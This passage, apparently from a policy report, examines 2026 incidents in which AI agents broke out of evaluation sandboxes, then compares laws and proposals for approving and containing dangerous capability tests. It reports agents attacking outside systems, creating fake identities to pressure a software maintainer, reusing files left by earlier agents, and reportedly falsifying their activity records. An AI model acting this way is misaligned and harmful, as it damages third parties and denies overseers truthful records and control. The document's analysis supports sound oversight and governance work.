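These are good rules, and the preliminary test is the most useful because it is meant to find flaws nobody has thought of. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. As of 31 August, the rules applied to unreleased models, and Anthropic was still writing similar ones for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without the usual protections against hacking.

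### The UK institute's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

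In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Some agents also used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI said it gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It switched off the filters to measure what the models could do at their best. Both choices were common among evaluators. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

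The announcement does not name the person or committee that approved the setting for this test. It calls the evaluation routine and the settings standard, which suggests that staff followed an existing practice instead of making a new decision. The developers had agreed that AISI could switch off their filters, but it is unclear whether they had also approved the internet access.

The sandbox protected AISI by separating the agents from the institute's other systems, which no agent tried to break into. It gave people outside much less protection. AISI says all its other evaluations already had detailed controls on network traffic. So the only tests without those controls were the ones in which agents were supposed to attack computers, even though an agent with internet access could do more damage in them than in most other tests.

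Two problems with the instructions made matters worse. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

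On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and checks that tasks have a permitted solution. It is adding detailed network controls to its hacking tests and introducing live monitoring that can block an action. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by METR.

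### A mistake and a decision

The two cases need different fixes. Someone reviewing Irregular's test would have read that the model had no internet access and might reasonably have approved it. Only a technical check, such as trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, would have shown that the plan was wrong about this. At AISI, the same check would have confirmed that the connection was open, as intended. AISI instead needed someone to ask whether the agents could get their tools from a stored copy, and whether a risk it had accepted for older models was still acceptable for Mythos 5.

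A deliberate choice is easier to defend because someone can weigh the benefit against the risk and add other protections. AISI did not take full advantage of this. It knew the connection was open, so it could have assigned someone to watch it and told the agents what not to do online. When a connection is accidental, nobody knows these precautions are needed. The false statement that there was no internet also gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

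AISI found its problem in about three days, while two of the four Anthropic breaches went unnoticed for months. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AISI's agents triggered a general security alarm, while the breaches at Irregular were rare and mixed in with thousands of permitted attacks. Still, it suggests that whoever provides the network should monitor it, since the developer may see only what the model writes and the commands it sends.

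An evaluator's independence from the developer did not help much in either case. AISI does not sell models, but it wanted the most informative test results, so it opened the connection. Like the developers, AISI needed an approver outside the testing team to reconsider live internet access for each new generation of models.

### Who tells whom

The people affected by an outside test may not have heard of the developer or the evaluator, so the two need to agree beforehand on who will contact them. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had broken into, though at the end of July it was still trying to reach one of them. By September it had notified everyone affected. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were told, but The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had informed regulators.

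The developers also need to know quickly, because the same model may be in use elsewhere. AISI discovered the behaviour on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, the day before both published their accounts. The 24-hour reporting deadline in the US policy on dangerous biology research would suit AI tests too, as long as the first report could be short and incomplete.

### More access for outsiders

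Before any of these incidents became public, researchers had mainly worried that outside evaluators had too little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, noted in January that outsiders had received a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They proposed three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
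|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question it and read its reasoning, including versions that don't refuse and with filters off | Minimal | At least 20 working days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| 2 | Also train it further and see how likely it thinks each possible next word is | Substantial | At least 20 working days | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | Also examine and change its internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 working days | Very large jumps in ability |

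Charnock and colleagues argue that better access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss, and gives governments and the public more reason to trust the results. They think developers could offer the second level now. The extra time would also make tests safer, because an evaluator with 20 working days can check its sandbox and read more of its records, which is hard to do in the two or three days Irregular usually has.

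The security risks the paper discusses are leaked trade secrets, stolen model weights and misuse by a dishonest evaluator. Its remedies include confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and keeping the model on the developer's servers. These protect the developer from the evaluator, but they would not have kept an agent inside Irregular's network. The first known Irregular breach happened in the same month as the paper, when outsiders had no reason to suspect it.

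The gap matters more at the higher levels because Charnock and colleagues would give outsiders the deepest access to the models with the largest jumps in ability, which are also the most likely to do serious harm if they escape. So each level should also set a minimum standard for the evaluator's containment. An organisation might be qualified to question a model at the first level but lack the security staff to train a more dangerous version at the second.

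Every additional test site adds some risk. If ten evaluators each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a containment failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10 per cent. Using a single specialist avoids having ten separate sandboxes, but in the Irregular case, mistakes at one firm exposed outsiders to models from four developers.

Evaluators could instead run their tests in the developer's own sandbox. That adds no new site, but the evaluator would depend on the developer for tools and records, and OpenAI's sandbox failed in July as well. For the most dangerous tests, a few well-equipped outside sites are probably the best compromise. Smaller evaluators could bring their tests there without building secure networks themselves.

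Outside testing is worth some added risk because it may be the last chance to notice a dangerous ability the developer missed. But that benefit comes mostly from the evaluator's expertise and freedom to report its findings, neither of which requires a live internet connection.

### OpenAI's promised controls

On 4 August OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside evaluators, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover monitoring, when to stop a test and whom to notify. Three days later, it said it would recommend security controls to its testing partners for riskier work.

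A recommendation may not be enough, because a partner under time pressure could ignore it. OpenAI could make the controls a condition of access to models with their safeguards off, as Anthropic now does for its unreleased models.

The objection to such conditions is that they give the developer power over the people who are supposed to check its work. The developer could call a test unsafe when it really fears an embarrassing result. Anthropic's rule on internet access carries this risk, because the company controls access to the model and works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

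A version of NIH's rule on lowering containment would reduce this risk. Either side could tighten the sandbox or stop a run, but neither could loosen the sandbox without the other's agreement, so the evaluator could not open an internet connection on its own. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can enforce a stop by cutting off the evaluator's access. If it does, it should have to give its reasons in writing, and the evaluator should be free to publish them along with a description of any test it could not run. This would make it harder for the developer to use safety as an excuse for stopping a test.

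## What the law requires before a dangerous AI test

Suppose a large AI developer tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its safeguards off. An agent leaves the sandbox, breaks into a stranger's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, but the owner spends $2 million on repairs.

In California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, the developer could start this test without anyone's permission. In the three states, it might not have to report the break-in. Four questions help to compare the laws that might apply: whether they cover an unreleased model, whether they set any containment for the test, whether anyone must approve the test before it starts, and what happens to the developer after the break-in.

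### Three states with one template

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025), the state's emergency services office. New York finished amending its RAISE Act in March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in July. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but some of its main duties begin a year later. Only California's law was in force during the break-ins of 2026.

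Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as sharing one core template, so California's version is a guide to most of the others. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later training, whether or not the developer releases them. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk can come from developing or using a model as well as from releasing it, so an agent that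 escapes during a test could create a catastrophic risk.

That threshold is far below civilisational-scale harm, and the law has no higher one, so a developer whose model might kill 60 people has the same legal duties as one whose model might kill millions.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics and follow it. The topics include capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the people who oversee it. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its protections when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". None of the ten topics covers how tests are contained or who approves them.

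One team's hacking test probably doesn't count as extensive internal use. The framework topic on internal risks is broader, and because the law does not define internal use, a regulator could argue that it includes testing a model. Even then, the developer would only have to describe in its framework how it handles the risk.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving a model to another organisation mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The developers who gave their models to Irregular would therefore not have owed a report for doing so. Irregular would have no duties under SB 53 unless it had also trained a frontier model.

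The legislatures of California and New York both wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But this statement is in the legislative findings, which explain why each legislature acted and impose no duty, so the developer decides what proportional care means for its own sandbox.

### When a company's own promise becomes law

SB 53's most useful rule for testing is that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If a framework promised that someone outside the testing team would approve the containment for every test run with safeguards off, skipping that approval would be illegal, which it wouldn't be under a voluntary policy alone.

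However, the developer writes the framework and may change it at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company therefore takes on less legal risk by promising less. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets SB 53 and the European rules, and that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A court would probably judge the company mainly by the governance framework, which covers internal models only in some cases. The July test may not have broken any promise in that framework.

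New York's wording is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, while California requires them to describe only their approach. New York also creates an office that can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements. The office could ask how developers contain their tests, which would at least show when a developer has no procedure for this.

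The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's fee, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no similar requirement.

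An annual audit can show that nobody had clear authority to stop a test, which would have been useful to know before July. But the audit comes too late to stop any particular test, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complied with the law's framework rules. If the framework doesn't mention test approvals, a developer could run the test in the example without approval and still pass the audit.

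California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires an audit. The first gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates. The second, AB 1405, became Chapter 178 of California's 2026 statutes, according to CalMatters. It creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

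SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating a model, although Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents it as a response to AI's risks and to inaction in Washington. For now, the law is useful mainly because it may create a supply of qualified auditors. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements.

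### Filing a form is not getting approval

New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is a little like a licence, and a developer that ignores it can be fined $1,000 a day.

The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but it doesn't have to describe any model, test or sandbox. Neither law lets the regulator reject a complete statement because a test is too dangerous. New York developers renew the statement every two years and Illinois developers every year, or sooner if the details change. The developer in the example could run hundreds of tests after filing once.

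Cities in California and Illinois can't fill this gap the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for genetic experiments in 1976. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state. A single statewide rule is easier for companies to follow, but it means San Francisco could not set up a residents' board to decide whether a laboratory may run its most dangerous AI tests.

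### Which break-ins a developer must report

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition leaves out most of what happened in 2026. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gets access to a model's weights, or takes or changes them without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
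- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce it. The table applies these rules to variations of the example.

| What the agent does | Does the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Copies files and causes $2 million in repair costs | Probably not |
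| Shuts down a hospital computer, and a patient is injured | Yes |
| Copies its own weights to the stranger's server, and nobody is hurt | Not for that reason alone |
| Hides its traffic from the developer's monitors | Perhaps, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The Hugging Face break-in caused no known death or injury, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests damage near $1 billion. It would be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law specifies. The agents in the UK institute's tests tried to deceive a software maintainer, not the AI developer. California's law on reporting AI incidents could therefore have been in force all year without requiring a report of most of these break-ins.

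The exception for evaluations makes the fourth category hard to apply to dangerous tests. A hacking test is designed to produce hacking, so an agent that also deceives its developer during the test should still fall under the category. But in open-ended exploration, the developer could argue that the test was designed to produce whatever the agent did, including deception. Limiting the exception to behaviour the developer had named in advance would rule out that argument.

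A fixed list spares officials thousands of reports about agents that tried and failed to reach a forbidden address. But a break-in at another organisation is rare and serious enough to report even when nobody is hurt, because the next one might involve the same model and a more important server.

California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the report goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger.

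Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to it. These summaries are the regulators' best chance to learn about a risky unreleased model before an accident. But they describe assessments the company has already made, so they won't include dangers it overlooked.

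Employees may be a better source of early warnings. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, even if nobody has been hurt. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates and pass the reports to directors at least quarterly. Such a reporting channel might have helped OpenAI in May, when the first warnings did not reach the right people. A quarterly summary would probably have reached the board too late, but the first report could have reached a manager immediately.

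### What the developer would pay

In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins report the same limits in Illinois. Large developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large ones.

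The developer in the example would not be fined for the break-in itself. It could be fined only for a missed report, a missing document, a false statement or a broken promise in its framework. A false statement about the sandbox is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This defence could well have protected OpenAI in July, because the company believed its sandbox was secure.

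California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, faces the same limits if his November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on SB 53. If a court treated each of the 80 incidents he alleges as a separate violation, it could impose at most $80 million under SB 53. To prove a violation, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI failed to do something the law required, such as follow its own framework, and not just that a model misbehaved.

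The server's owner would have to rely on ordinary law. New York's RAISE Act does not itself give victims a right to sue, and neither does the version of the Illinois bill that the General Assembly debated. The owner could still sue for negligence and argue that a careful developer would have closed the connection. New York's law expressly lets the developer argue that someone else was responsible, which would matter when a developer and an evaluator share the work, as at Irregular. In California, SB 813 makes an audit under its standards relevant to such a lawsuit but not decisive, which gives developers a modest reason to get one.

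Criminal law fits this example poorly. The main US computer-crime statute generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. A developer whose agent escaped by accident usually did not intend the access or know about it. The developer would have a weaker defence if staff saw the agent on a stranger's server and let it continue.

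### The European Union's exemption for testing

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines, but it may not cover the model in the example. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. It also exempts models built and used only for scientific research.

The exemption for early testing does not cover tests in "real world conditions", which in the Act means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, for example using new hiring software on real applicants. A sandbox test that reaches the internet by accident probably doesn't count as one, although it can harm real people in much the same way. It is harder to say whether a test with a deliberately open connection, like the one at the UK institute, counts.

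The Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market, cover development more fully. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks from its development as well as its use, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe cannot sensibly wait until release to address these duties.

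The Act may not cover a model that will never leave the laboratory, like OpenAI's July prototype. The guidelines treat later versions from the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the Act might cover the prototype if it came from the same main training run as a product. If it came from a separate run, it would probably fall outside the Act. OpenAI could therefore have had fewer legal duties for the prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the prototype did more of the damage.

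The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter ties effort to risk more closely than the American laws do. Providers run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before release. They must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could. They also state which kinds of thieves their security should stop, and may add protection in stages as the model becomes more capable. The chapter cites both proportionality and precaution.

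The Code also comes closest to a containment rule. Its security measures include sandboxes around models, to guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages the company's systems. This is an improvement on SB 53, but the aim is mostly to protect the model and the developer. In the example, the agent attacked a third party without copying its weights.

Signatories may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A developer that took this seriously would make that judgement before a dangerous test as well as before release. However, each developer sets its own criteria and makes the judgement itself, so no outsider has to agree.

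The European rules are more demanding after the break-in, if they cover the model. A serious incident under the Act can include serious harm to property, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The developer would have a weak case for not reporting the breach of a stranger's server.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. They mostly apply to models on the market, and none requires a developer to get the Commission's consent before a capability test.

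### The White House accord, Britain and China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These could improve how a company approves its tests, but the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores them. California could enforce the same promises if the company copied them into its SB 53 framework.

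Britain has an expert testing institute, AISI, but no statute gives it power over developers. It tests models because companies agree to provide them, so it can't stop a company from running its own test. No British law on frontier AI specified how AISI had to contain its agents in July.

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, focus on services for the public, some of which need a security assessment and an official filing. Companies that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. China's research-ethics rules, also from 2023, apply to companies as well as universities and require a committee's approval before certain research with ethical risks may start. A second group of experts must also review some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for situations that put safety or health at risk.

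A test of an autonomous hacking agent could plausibly fall under the ethics rules, but the rules were not written for capability tests, and officials might read them more narrowly. The first approver would also be the institution's own committee. It might share the weaknesses of American biosafety committees, but the experiment would need its consent before starting.

Many countries have no settled system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information from 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and the same was true of limits on what AI systems may do. The conference is based in China, and its assessment does not measure how well the rules work. The report recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment when the harm could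 be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds and shutdown methods decided in advance.

### Whether any law requires approval first

The three American state laws, the EU's rules on general-purpose models and British law on AI do not require prior approval for the hacking test in the example. People who want stricter rules often say that no law requires prior approval for a capability test, but that claim is too broad if it means every test in every country.

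China's ethics rules are the most important possible exception. The EU also requires official approval before some high-risk systems, such as hiring software, are tested in real-world conditions, although a trial counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. In the United States, an ethics board must normally approve a federally funded study in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. Governments therefore already accept prior approval for some tests, but these rules apply because of who takes part, who pays or what the system is for. In the United States, a privately funded hacking test with no human subjects can fall outside all of them.

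| Law or agreement | Does it cover unreleased models? | Does it set containment for tests? | Does anyone have to approve the test? | What follows the example's break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, but the developer must follow its own framework | No | Probably no report. Up to $1 million for each violation of the law |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | No, but the framework must be detailed | No, only a company filing | Probably no report. Up to $1 million, then $3 million, per violation |
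| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Yes | No, but an auditor checks the framework from 2028 | No, only a company filing | Same as New York |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assessors could examine them | No | No | SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence if the victim sues |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly, mainly if the developer plans a release | The Code includes sandboxes, mainly to protect the model | No, for capability tests | Probably a report within five days if the rules apply. Fines up to 3% of turnover for violations |
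| White House accord | It could, through internal controls | No binding standard | No binding requirement | No legal penalty |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | No AI-specific rule | No | Ordinary civil and criminal law |
| China | The ethics rules may | Possibly, as a condition of ethics approval | Possibly, from an ethics committee | Possible penalties if the research lacked a required approval |

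## Proposals for approval by someone outside the developer

Since most laws on AI don't require anyone's consent before a capability test, several people have proposed ways to give outsiders a say. The mildest proposal is to publish the name of the person who decides, and the strongest is to let a government agency refuse permission. Most of these proposals concern training and releasing models, so applying them to tests takes some interpretation.

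Suppose a developer's researchers want to take a trained but unreleased model, switch off its refusals, let it write and run code, and leave it to explore its own abilities for two weeks. They have no task list because they are looking for abilities that nobody has thought of.

### Approving limits instead of tasks

A task list would not help the approver much when the team hopes to see the model do something unplanned. A broad list, such as "explore hacking, biology and persuasion", would permit nearly anything. A list of 100 specific exercises would be easy to review, but the team would have to stop whenever the model did something not on it.

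But the approver can check the limits of the run before it starts. Someone can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, or order a practice stop and time it, without knowing what the model will do. An approval for the two weeks might set these conditions:

- **Reach.** The sandbox has no internet connection, and the model gets its software from a stored copy.
- **Resources.** The team may use a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of agents, which may not contact each other.
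- **Time.** The approval expires after 14 days. Someone outside the team reads the records after the first day and the first week, and the run continues only if that person agrees.
- **Automatic stops.** The run ends if an agent gets past any layer of the sandbox, contacts another agent or alters its records, or if the monitoring fails.
- **Surprises.** The run pauses if the model shows an ability that the approver had assumed it lacked.

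The rule on surprises needs the most judgement, because the team wants surprises and cannot stop the run for each one. The approver should therefore write down which abilities would make the limits inadequate, and the run should pause when one of those appears. For example, an unexpected ability to find flaws in the sandbox's own software weakens the sandbox, but an unexpected ability in chemistry does not if the sandbox contains no laboratory equipment.

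Writing the stopping rules in advance also helps. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to the rules of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level set while everyone was calm. OpenAI's responders seem to have had no such rule on 27 June.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The system that watches the agent would keep the agent's activity record, because an agent might falsify its own. According to a United Nations panel they cite, OpenAI's agents falsified their records in July.

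### Named decision-makers and public records

Of these proposals, *Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, would shift the least power to people outside the developer, at least in its first step. It defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. By this definition, an auditor who can only warn has no control.

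The paper asks every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who in the company can refuse, and who is responsible if they agree?
- Which outsiders check the decision, and what can they do if they disagree with it?
- What happens when AI systems help to build new ones faster than people can check them?

A good answer includes a name, a date, a number that others can verify, and a stop that someone has used or tested. If nobody has tested the stop, the company should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues find it most informative to count how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A count of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops may show either careful supervision or poor planning.

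One proposal would have developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also say in advance which checks it must finish before the next step. The two figures can show that a company is starting new work before it understands the results of its earlier work. They don't measure safety, because a long review can still be a bad one.

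For now they ask only for publication, since a developer can publish alone, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. The next step is a contract that lets an outsider stop some activities. The last is a law, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company might withdraw if stopping would be expensive.

Under the first step, a senior manager would sign off on the two-week exploration before it began. The record would include the evidence, any objections and how they were handled, and whether anyone could still stop the run and undo its effects. The pay of whoever challenged the plan could not depend on it going ahead. This would improve on what happened in July, when OpenAI did not say who had approved its test or the restart. But the manager could still approve a bad plan, and no outsider could block it.

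The contract would put a supervisor inside the company, paid from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. The supervisor would raise concerns first with a senior manager, then with the board, and then with an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could also stop very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents operating outside a sandbox.

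The two-week exploration is none of these, because it takes place inside a sandbox. The supervisor would have power over it only if the team asked for a live connection or an agent escaped. Adding safeguards-off exploration to the list would close this gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a good reason to add it when they argue that letting a system run should require two people's agreement beforehand if it acts faster than people can respond.

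To support starting small, the paper lists 50 older ways of checking power, from juries to product recalls, and says almost all began as a single rule. For example, New York's banks examined each other through a shared clearing house long before the law required supervision. But the list includes only arrangements that survived, so it doesn't show how many similar ones failed. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

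### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They would examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised the evaluators the right to publish without its editorial control.

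Anthropic largely kept this promise with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings. METR may criticise the redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material.

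Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It has the lowest of the company's three levels of access, and evaluators at that level need approval to publish.

OpenAI promised similar access, but its November agreements cover narrower tasks. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This condition matters especially when evaluators learn about problems by talking to staff.

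Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, covers the dispute over three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dispute might discourage a worried engineer from telling an evaluator about a badly contained test. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

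At Anthropic, METR's team could presumably read the plan for the two-week exploration, inspect the sandbox and ask difficult questions. Anthropic would still approve the run, and METR could not stop it. METR could publish a critical report, but the exploration might well be over by then. The prospect of such a report gives managers a reason to listen, but those who expect the test to go well may not worry much about it.

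Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors also have independent funding, a known series of escalating steps and the power to act. Anthropic's terms partly address the funding. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators may not own a stake in the company or depend on it financially. But the evaluators have no power to act, and supervisors who do have that power do not always use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

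### Notice, then assessment, then permission to train

Government could also become involved before a model exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a Cambridge paper posted online in July 2025, describes a gradual route to this:

1. A developer tells the government about a planned training run that will use more than a set amount of computing power.
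2. As models become more dangerous, the government also requires a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case like those for nuclear power plants. It covers the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its plans for testing.
3. Eventually, the developer needs the regulator's approval. If the regulator is not satisfied that the risk is low enough, the run does not go ahead.

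Capability thresholds usually take effect only after a test. Using computing power as the trigger partly solves this problem, because a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use before it knows what the model can do. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Belfield admits that his proposals would make much less sense if better methods let developers build dangerous models with far less hardware.

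He thinks the burden would be small, because only a few companies can do such training runs, and each does only one or two a year. Tests are much more frequent, so a regulator could not review each one in the same way. But the application includes plans for testing, so the regulator could approve the two-week exploration as part of the application. The developer would then commit to the sandbox, the time limit and the stopping rules before training began, when it was under less pressure to finish.

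The approval would rely entirely on forecasts, which is a weakness because a model might finish training months later with much better hacking skills than anyone expected. The regulator should therefore approve the exploration only provisionally, and confirm the approval after safer tests in which the finished model has no tools.

Belfield would enforce the rules through access to advanced chips, which every large training run needs. Auditors could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded too slowly might be in use for an undeclared run. These checks would be less useful for catching an undeclared test, because two weeks of exploration could use only a tiny fraction of the chips that training needs.

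### An agency that can refuse

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most detailed recent case for a powerful regulator. He called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models and would regulate his own company. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that he based the proposal on the US aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they carry passengers.

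Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's summary of the essay, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposal would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed companies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. An agency would also set levels of ability that models could not exceed without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei does not suggest figures.

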